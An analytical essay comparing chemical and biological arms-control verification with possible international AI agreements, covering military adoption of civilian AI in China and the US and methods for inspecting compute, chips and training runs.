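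Accusers also risk looking foolish if inspectors find nothing, even if the accusation is true. The host government can delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country, which may be long enough to remove a small laboratory. It could then cite the inspection as evidence of its innocence. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without requesting an inspection.

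Governments have found less confrontational ways to get evidence. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW for technical help in identifying the agent. In Syria, the director-general negotiated special missions with the government. These missions established many facts, but they depended on Syrian cooperation, which got worse. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites.

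The unused power may still deter some states, because they cannot be sure it will stay unused. But this effect presumably weakens each time a suspicion arises and no request follows.

### Four explanations for the difference

The record of the two treaties only partly supports Wasil and colleagues' conclusion that verification is essential. States destroyed their declared chemical weapons under inspection, and the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale on the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors. But Syria cheated on the chemical weapons treaty despite inspections, and the United States gave up its biological weapons without being inspected. The Soviet government also probably would not have signed the biological weapons treaty in 1972 if the British verification clause had stayed in.

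Military usefulness explains more. President Nixon gave up biological weapons, which were slow and unpredictable, when he already had nuclear ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of them, more than two years before the convention opened for signature. Gas had become less useful against troops with masks and suits, and Syria's government used it largely against people without them. But usefulness depends partly on who is judging. Soviet planners wanted biological weapons for a major war, although American planners had decided to do without them.

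Industry support helps explain why only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors. Chemical companies helped design the inspections and tested them at their own plants. They had an incentive to support the treaty because it restricts trade in some chemicals with states that haven't joined. American drug companies were much more worried about their secrets and lobbied against parts of the biological protocol.

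Stigma does not explain the difference well, since most people find germ warfare at least as repellent as gas. Stigma may explain why states that cheat hide their programmes and why few states have started one. CBW Events credits the biological convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading widely, even though the convention has no inspectors.

Two treaties are too few to settle the question, especially since one dates from the Cold War and the other from just after it. Most plausibly, governments gave up weapons they no longer valued much, and inspections then let them confirm that their rivals had done the same. This is discouraging for efforts to ban military AI. Armed forces value it highly, so a ban would have to depend more on verification than the chemical weapons ban did.

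### What would a schedule of AI systems list?

An AI equivalent of Schedule 1 might list systems with almost no civilian use, such as software that selects people as weapon targets. Schedule 2 might list systems one step away from those, such as models that track a person through drone footage, which rescue teams also use. Schedule 3 might cover very large general-purpose models and the data centres used to train them. The hospital's translation model would probably not be on any list, so only a purpose test could cover the army's adaptation of it.

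Checking quantities would help much less with AI than it does with chemicals. Inspectors can question a dye factory that holds 20 tonnes more of a chemical than it needs, but an army needs only one copy of a targeting model and can make a thousand more at almost no cost.

Drafters could instead count the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the amount they needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²³ in five years, or one thirty-second as much. A threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would miss it, and one low enough to catch it would also cover many more civilian models.

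The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules stay current longer than a list of AI models would, because sarin is the same molecule it was in 1997, while a developer can retrain a listed model into a slightly different one in an afternoon. Even the chemical schedules can lag badly. Soviet chemists developed Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s, but the treaty's members did not decide to list them until November 2019. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

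A list of functions would go out of date more slowly than a list of models or a FLOP threshold. An entry such as "software that selects human targets" would still make sense in ten years. But inspectors would have to work out what a system is for, which is the question the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals were meant to simplify.

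## How does civilian AI reach armed forces?

Armed forces buy much of their AI, often from companies and universities that also work for civilians. China, which sponsors WAICO, and the United States both do this. Military researchers in China have also adapted a model that an American company released to the public, and the American military has used a commercial chatbot model in war. An organisation limited to the "civilian domain" will therefore deal with some of the companies and universities that supply its members' armed forces.

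### China's policy of military-civil fusion

*Military-civil fusion* is the Chinese government's policy of bringing the civilian economy and the defence industry closer together. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence plans. His government wants civilian technology to reach the People's Liberation Army (PLA) faster and new companies to compete with the old arms makers. Officials now use the phrase less often in public, but the policy's goals appear unchanged.

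The policy does not prove that any particular Chinese laboratory works for the army. The PLA's purchasing documents are better evidence, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has examined them in two studies.

### Who sells AI to the Chinese army?

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked some of the results by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the researchers focused on the 338 that won two or more.

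Of those 338, 72 per cent (243) were companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. These "nontraditional vendors" won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions.

Nontraditional vendors look less important when measured by money instead of number of contracts. Their average contract was worth about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies. Among contracts with a price listed in the notice, state-owned companies received about 63 per cent of the money that went to the 338 suppliers, and nontraditional vendors received 26 per cent. Of the fifteen suppliers that won the most contracts, eleven were state-owned companies or research institutions with long-standing defence ties.

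The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a system that processes and translates speech. It used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, which is known for speech recognition and translation software, and iFlytek executives were among its owners after the two separated. An army is evidently buying technology similar to the invented hospital translator in the earlier example from people who also build it for civilians.

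Civilian universities also sell to the PLA. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian register of defence links rates "low risk", won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles navigate.

The data exclude classified contracts and lack some notices from early 2023. Company ownership in China is often opaque, so many of the nontraditional vendors probably have indirect ties to the state. The contracts with a stated price add up to $535.5 million, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. "AI-related" also includes logistics systems and virtual-reality training, so a contract does not prove that a supplier builds weapons. McFaul and colleagues also do not claim that military-civil fusion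 brought these suppliers in. Chinese technology companies were already growing quickly, and some would have looked for military customers without the policy.

### What the Chinese army asks for

The second study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers what the PLA wants to buy. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. A language model translated the requests. The researchers then read a large subset and consulted the Chinese text when they analysed a request.

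The PLA asked for software to recognise targets on land, at sea and in space, and especially to find submarines. It also asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and for tools to make and detect deepfakes, recognise faces, and rapidly translate Ukrainian documents. The requests are unusually detailed, probably because the PLA wanted to attract commercial companies that had not worked for it before.

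A request shows what one part of the army wanted, which may differ from what it received. Many budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months, so much of this work was probably experimental. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. They warn that the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a sensor has to detect. Outsiders would struggle to check the findings, because the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

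Chinese officials reject the suggestion that military-civil fusion is unusual or threatening. The foreign ministry has said that combining military and civilian development is common international practice and that the United States does it too. Some companies deny having any military ties. Tencent, for example, said the Pentagon was mistaken to list it as a "Chinese military company" in January 2025.

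The foreign ministry's reply is largely right about the United States. But the ministry also concedes that Chinese civilian technology reaches the army, and a rival government considering joint projects through WAICO would worry about this.

### How commercial AI entered the Maven system

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) also seeks out commercial AI, though it has no policy called military-civil fusion. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four contracts provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other.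 The companies were also to help the Pentagon anticipate the risks of future models, according to a passage published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

The best-known military project to use commercial AI is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying the company should not be "in the business of war", as Democracy Now! reports. The project continued, with the data company Palantir taking over Google's work.

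Palantir's main product for the project is the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. The software combines data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map. Computer-vision models draw boxes around possible targets on the screen. An operator can select a target, compare the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or missile available to strike it, order the strike, and watch the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using the system matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

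Large language models came later. Palantir and Anthropic agreed in November 2024 to make Anthropic's model, Claude, available on classified networks, where it powered Maven's language functions. Operators can ask such a model questions in plain English or have it look for patterns in thousands of detections. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

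The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on these strikes at once, and planners had presumably prepared some of them in advance, so this average does not show how long anyone spent on a single target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total had reached 13,000 after a month.

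Claude was apparently not the only commercial model involved. In June 2026, in a lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centres, the US government said it had used his company's AI to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*).

### What is known about the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 dead, 120 of them children. Other counts range from 157 to more than 170. American officials have told several news organisations that US forces carried out the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

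By most accounts, the Americans relied on outdated information. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military base, but had been open for several years and had its own website. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site long before the war, but the people choosing targets missed the analyst's note, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder.

Sources disagree about AI's role in the Minab strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the unreleased Pentagon review reportedly lists reliance on Maven among the causes, along with old intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. People who spoke to Semafor for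 *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed humans. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. Software could have recommended the site because a database still listed it as military, and an officer could have approved it for the same reason. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that mistakes often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors.

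Claude's role is even less clear. The Decoder reports that the model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web. If Anthropic could not tell how the military had used its model on a classified network, a civilian organisation in Shanghai would be even less able to find out.

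Iran signed WAICO's agreement five months after the strike. In November its UN ambassador told the Security Council that technology should be for "exclusively peaceful purposes, not aggression, domination or violations of state sovereignty". The contrast with aggression suggests that Iran takes "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive", which would leave it free to use AI in its own defence.

### A licence that banned military use

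Some AI companies try to control military use through their licences and contracts. Like an assistance condition, these terms cover only what the company supplies.

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, which are the numbers the models learned during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the models on their own computers. Llama's licence barred military use, but *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) found that Chinese military researchers had used the models.

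Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences turned a Llama model with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, which answers military questions and analyses publicly available intelligence. Engineers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to plan radar jamming in a simulated air battle and reported that their jamming strategies scored about 25 to 31 per cent higher. Researchers linked to the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama to direct simulated troops.

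This kind of adaptation is cheap. One method Cheung describes, *low-rank adaptation*, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

New weights = W + B × A

W is one of the large grids of numbers in the original model. In a 13-billion-weight Llama, a typical grid has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26.2 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, a common choice, they contain 81,920 numbers in total, so the army's programmers would train only 0.3 per cent as many numbers as W contains.

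The evidence comes from research papers and simulations, so it does not show that Chinese forces have used Llama in combat. ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, at military questions, but Vicuna was a small academic model and more than a year old when Cheung wrote. Meta called any PLA use unauthorised and against its policy, but it could not take back the copies. Cheung calls such licence terms "paper tigers". Outsiders learned of the breach only because the researchers published their work.

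Three days after Cheung's article appeared, Meta relaxed the ban for its own government, announcing that American defence agencies and contractors could use Llama for national security. On the same day Scale AI, one of those contractors, presented a version called Defense Llama. Because the ban was company policy, Meta could change it without anyone else's approval.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

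A company has more control over a model if it doesn't release the weights, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how much. Anthropic allowed a wide range of military work but kept contract bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Using the model to help choose targets in Iran would not have breached the ban on autonomous warfare if a human approved each strike.

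Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this chronology, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

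Anthropic went to court and got two different results. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had punished the company unlawfully. The judge blocked the wider blacklisting but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington reviewed the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement security law and upheld it by two votes to one. Defense News called the decision a victory for President Trump (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

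Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands. The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, saying that it wanted to avoid depending on one vendor, according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. OpenAI said that its deal had stronger safeguards than Anthropic's. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed in March to add protections against domestic surveillance, though they had not yet signed the new wording when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported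 it. The Intercept (2026) later reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", one that would rarely decline a military request. OpenAI denies that this request reached the final contract.

Anthropic's bans probably caused the Pentagon some delay. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that classified systems had depended on a single AI vendor and he could not easily switch on other models. The dispute also made the terms of military AI contracts much more public. But there is no sign that the Pentagon gave up a weapon or a surveillance programme because of the bans.

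The Pentagon could switch suppliers because several companies offered comparable models. A supplier's limit would constrain the military more if no other company could do the work, or if all of them insisted on the same terms. American companies can at least refuse in public and sue, as Anthropic did. A Chinese company would probably find that harder, and no similar case appears to be known in China.

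### The five routes from civilian AI to military use

The American and Chinese cases show five main ways civilian AI reaches armed forces. The table assumes a civilian AI body like WAICO, with no right to inspect laboratories or demand reports.

| Route | Example | What the body would see |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | iFlytek Digital's speech and translation contract | Only what governments or companies publish |
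| Open weights | Meta offering Llama to US defence agencies | The release, but not what users do with it |
| Shared staff and research | Tsinghua University's work for the PLA | Who takes part in the body's own projects |
| Cloud access | Claude on classified US networks | Nothing, unless the body supplies the computing itself |
| Adaptation after release | ChatBIT | Nothing, unless the developers publish |

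Procurement is probably the largest route, and the body would have no part in it. Procurement also includes ordinary commercial hardware. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a new Russian attack drone, the V2U, searched for targets by itself using a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia processor of a type sold for robots. Russia and China have both joined WAICO's agreement, but the agreement is limited to civilian AI, so WAICO has no reason to ask either country about the drone.

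The route through staff and research is the most visible to such a body, because it would know who attended its courses and worked on its projects. People can also move between civilian and military work in ways it would not notice. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer, as reserve officers. In China, a former senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded Tengden, a company that has sold combat drones to the PLA's missile force.

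WAICO would be closest to the start of the open-weights route, because one of its functions is joint work on open-source AI. It could record which models its members released together, but anyone could then download a copy. This leaves open whether such cooperation adds much to military strength, and whether inspectors with real powers could find the copies that armed forces had adapted.

Even the visible part would take some work to interpret. If a Tsinghua researcher joined a WAICO project on medical translation, the Secretariat would see the university's name on the application, but it would have to search the PLA's award notices to learn that Tsinghua had won seven military AI contracts. The notices might not show whether this researcher had worked on any of those contracts.

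## Could inspectors tell military AI from civilian AI?

To tell whether a state was building military AI, inspectors would have to find out how much compute (processing power for AI) it has, what it trains with that compute, and what it uses the trained models for. Each is harder to verify than the one before.

Compute is the easiest to check because it is physical. A large data centre holds thousands of specialised chips, draws as much electricity as a town and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Training is harder to check because the building looks the same whether the chips are training a model to predict the weather or to find submarines. Inspectors would need internal records, which contain the developer's most valuable secrets. Using a model leaves the least evidence because anyone with a copy can run it elsewhere, as the army in the earlier example does with the hospital's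 translation model.

Inspectors could therefore have good evidence of how much compute a state has and still know little about what the state uses it for. One state could use a million chips only to recommend films, while another could run its army's targeting software on a few hundred.

### Why some dual-use technologies are easier to limit

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have agreed to limit many weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties of a technology to explain why states limit some weapons and not others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military version from its civilian one. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

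Inspectors have to look more closely when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike. Close inspection is risky for the inspected state if the technology is widely used, because inspectors who come to check one weapon also learn about others. When both problems occur together, governments refuse the inspections that would make an agreement credible. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

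| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements | Nuclear material: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: no agreement |

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time, as happened with rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

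The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. One difficulty was that a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and by the late 1970s both countries had such craft or were building them. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose sensitive information and create an unacceptable risk. Bad relations do not fully explain the failure, since the two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979, while the first round was stalling.

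Vaynman and Volpe tested the argument on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some changed over time. They found strong support in 23 cases, moderate support in one and no clear evidence either way in five. But they graded the cases themselves, and some grades look generous. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone, although their summary of results lists no attempt to limit them and states may never have wanted to.

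### Is AI in the dead zone?

AI is not one of the 29 cases, because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons. In their conclusion, they extend the argument to AI and expect that efforts to control the technology will face "insurmountable challenges".

One way to distinguish military technology from civilian technology is to compare how the two look, how they are developed and deployed, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart by most of these criteria. Both kinds of model are files of numbers, often of the same size. Developers can build both on the same chips with the same methods until the last stage of training, which may take only days.

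Inspectors could identify military AI more easily once it is deployed, because a model inside a missile or on a classified network is plainly in military hands. But those are the systems armed forces are least willing to let foreigners inspect.

AI is also highly integrated. Armies use it for everything from payroll to targeting, so inspecting it can reveal military secrets. Suppose an inspector tests the army's version of the translation model with sample radio messages. If it handles the jargon of a particular foreign tank brigade unusually well, the inspector can guess that the army has been listening to that brigade. The brigade could then change its codes, and the army would lose a source of intelligence.

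The verdict does not apply to every kind of military AI. Software that steers a missile towards a ship has a narrow purpose, and few civilians need it. Large data centres are easy to recognise, even when it is hard to tell what they are being used for. The dead zone best describes general-purpose models, which armed forces increasingly want.

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, adds that how easily outsiders can tell civilian from military uses depends on the country as well as the technology. Where a government can direct private companies, or where civilian and military industries are closely linked, foreigners will suspect even an ordinary civilian project. From the 1990s the United States approved exports of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly strengthen its armed forces. As civilian and military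 uses became harder to separate, American officials moved towards restrictions on the whole country, including the October 2022 controls on advanced chips.

Kot studied only China but warns against contrasting Chinese state capitalism too sharply with the American market economy. The warning is fair because the Pentagon has signed contracts with most of the leading American AI companies, so a Chinese official would have similar trouble deciding which American data centres are civilian.

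### What could inspectors check?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of how states could check each other's AI. It proposes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle work alone, so a state trying to cheat would have to get past all six.

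A state would first confidentially declare its large data centres and what they do. Inspectors would then check that the declared work took place and followed the rules, that the same data centres did no other large-scale work, and that the state was not hiding any other large data centres. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The table compares the main methods.

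| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What the inspected state exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips and where they are | Feasible for new chips, harder for old ones | Locations of data centres |
| Data-centre inspection | Number and type of chips on site | Usable now | Layout and security of the site |
| On-chip records | Which code, data and models a chip ran | Needs more secure chips | Little if the security works, a great deal if it fails |
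| Checks on declared training | Whether the reported work took place and accounts for the compute | Important technical problems remain | Models and data, unless special precautions protect them |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Usable now | Whatever staff let slip |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Usable now | Depends on what staff may report |
| National intelligence | Potentially anything, including military use | In use now | Whatever the other side can find |

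### Counting the chips

A registry would track each AI chip from the factory to its destruction. Inspectors would visit a random sample to confirm that the chips were where their owners said, perhaps using cameras and serial numbers that are hard to copy. Few companies make advanced chips, which would make new ones easier to track, but the millions of older chips already in use would also have to be traced.

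Governments may dislike revealing where their data centres are. But Baker notes in his earlier study of nuclear verification that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was surely more sensitive.

Random sampling is good at detecting the removal of many chips but poor at detecting the removal of a few. Suppose a state has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the state has moved only eight chips, the chance falls to about 2.4 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the eight missing, the inspectors would need to check about 31,000.

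A registry also covers only the chips that its rules name. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track chips, covers only specialised AI accelerators, leaving out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. That is sensible for very large training runs, which would be slow and expensive on the excluded hardware, but the omission matters more for small jobs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspectors' visits to data centres as "currently deployable", although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector could count the racks, compare the chips with the registry and look for hidden rooms. The most demanding audit, which combines short-notice visits with constant monitoring and the destruction of sample hardware, is not yet feasible.

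Inspectors who visit still learn little about what the chips are doing, because a rack that trains a medical model looks like one that trains a targeting model. In a commercial data centre, neighbouring racks may also belong to banks, hospitals and the defence ministry, all of which would object to closer examination.

### Checking what the chips trained

Inspectors could learn more if the chips kept records. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate each time it trained a model, stating which code and data were used. With a related feature, *confidential computing*, the chip could run an agreed test on a secret model and release only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of test with Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software.

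If the features worked perfectly, inspectors could learn a lot without seeing any secrets. But their security record is poor. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in such technology from Intel and its rival AMD. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Also, neither China nor the United States would readily trust records from the other's chips if it could not examine them.

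Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because both sides could examine a simple device more easily than an AI chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a recorder on the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The recorder would store *hashes* of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the stored hashes. The method covers only data centres that inspectors already know about.

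Inspectors could also repeat part of a training run. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. An inspector could pick two consecutive copies at random, train the earlier one on the declared data and check whether the result roughly matches the later one. A dishonest developer might fake copies that pass this test, so researchers are working on ways to detect fakes. To protect the developer's secrets, the two sides could run the test on a computer they guard together and release only a short result such as "pass".

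Repeating a declared run cannot show that the developer did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, inspectors could compare the electricity a data centre used with the amount its declared work needed. If a company reported work for 8,000 chips but drew enough power for 10,000, it would need to explain the difference. Such measurements are imprecise, however, and can miss small jobs.

Company records could help inspectors tell military AI from civilian AI. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job with its chip-hours, user and purpose. They designed the logs to check whether companies had slowed research on more capable AI. They accept that a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logs, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. That might be enough to verify a slowdown, because a company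 would have to move a large share of its compute to gain much by cheating.

### What people might reveal

Large AI projects need many people, which makes them hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Inspectors could interview staff separately and look for contradictions. The questions would have to stay within agreed limits, so that interviews about chip use did not expose trade secrets.

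A whistleblower programme would show employees part of what their employer had declared and give them a safe way to dispute it. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings, since a government could block telephone calls and emails. Paying whistleblowers can also help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites a US financial regulator's programme that pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million.

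These methods work better on companies than on armies. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret military project would be committing a serious crime in most countries. A small project also has fewer people who could talk, and AI may reduce that number further by doing more of the engineering.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres without a state's permission, using satellites and tracking chip imports, large payments and electricity use. The state can try to hide the data centres by building underground, pumping waste heat into a lake or buying through front companies. Spies and intercepted messages may still reveal what a model is for, which meters in a data centre cannot do. For example, a source in a defence ministry could report that the army was using the hospital translator.

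But intelligence agencies protect their sources, so other governments often have to take an accusation on trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on China and the United States to watch each other. This would work only if the country could tell whether an accusation was sincere or made for political advantage. WAICO would have the same problem, because it has no known inspectors and no intelligence service of its own.

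### How much compute does a military adaptation need?

The size of a job largely determines whether these methods can find it. For most language models, the compute needed for training is roughly:

FLOP = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Each weight is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training software calculates how to correct the weight.

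The most powerful models in 2024 were trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Wasil and colleagues. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. With 10,000 chips, it would last about 29 days.

Suppose an army adapts a finished model with 70 billion weights to military language, using 2.4 billion tokens of text. That is a generous amount, enough to fill about 20,000 books. The formula gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10⁹), or about 10²¹ FLOP. The job takes 700 chip-hours, so eight chips could finish it in less than four days.

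| | Large training run | Military adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 6.9 million | 700 |
| Equipment and time | 10,000 chips for 29 days | 8 chips for under 4 days |
| Power, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling | 14 megawatts | 11 kilowatts |

The adaptation needs a ten-thousandth of the compute. Its eight chips fit in one server and draw about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car, so satellites would not detect them. Low-rank adaptation would cut the compute by about another third, because it skips the operations needed to update the original weights. A model with 13 billion weights, the size Chinese military researchers used for ChatBIT, would need less than a day on the same server even if all its weights were updated.

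The army would not need a secret server either. If inspectors could account for all but 6 per cent of the compute in the large run, the missing 417,000 or so chip-hours would be enough for nearly 600 such adaptations. Better auditing would reduce that number, but inspectors would need to cut their error to about 0.01 per cent to detect a single adaptation.

Running the model also takes little computing power. Translation takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Even at a tenth of the speed assumed above, the eight chips could process nearly 200 million tokens a day. If a message and its translation total 200 tokens, the army could translate almost a million intercepted messages a day with one server.

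Inspectors could probably find the training of a very large model, but they would be unlikely to notice an army adapting one. The training itself may not look military. Claude's training would have looked civilian to any inspector, but the model was later used in the Maven targeting system.

Baker and colleagues recognise this limit. They say their methods might verify restrictions on specialising large models for military purposes, perhaps through limits on training with weapons data, but they add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. A ban on such data in large models would therefore cover an army that trained a powerful general-purpose military model from scratch, but not one that used small models for narrow tasks.

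### What better algorithms do to compute thresholds

Many proposed agreements use a compute threshold. States would have to declare any training run above, say, 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors would ignore smaller ones. This works only if dangerous capabilities need that much compute.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had contributed more than compute to recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, and 10,000 chips would complete it in about nine and a half months.

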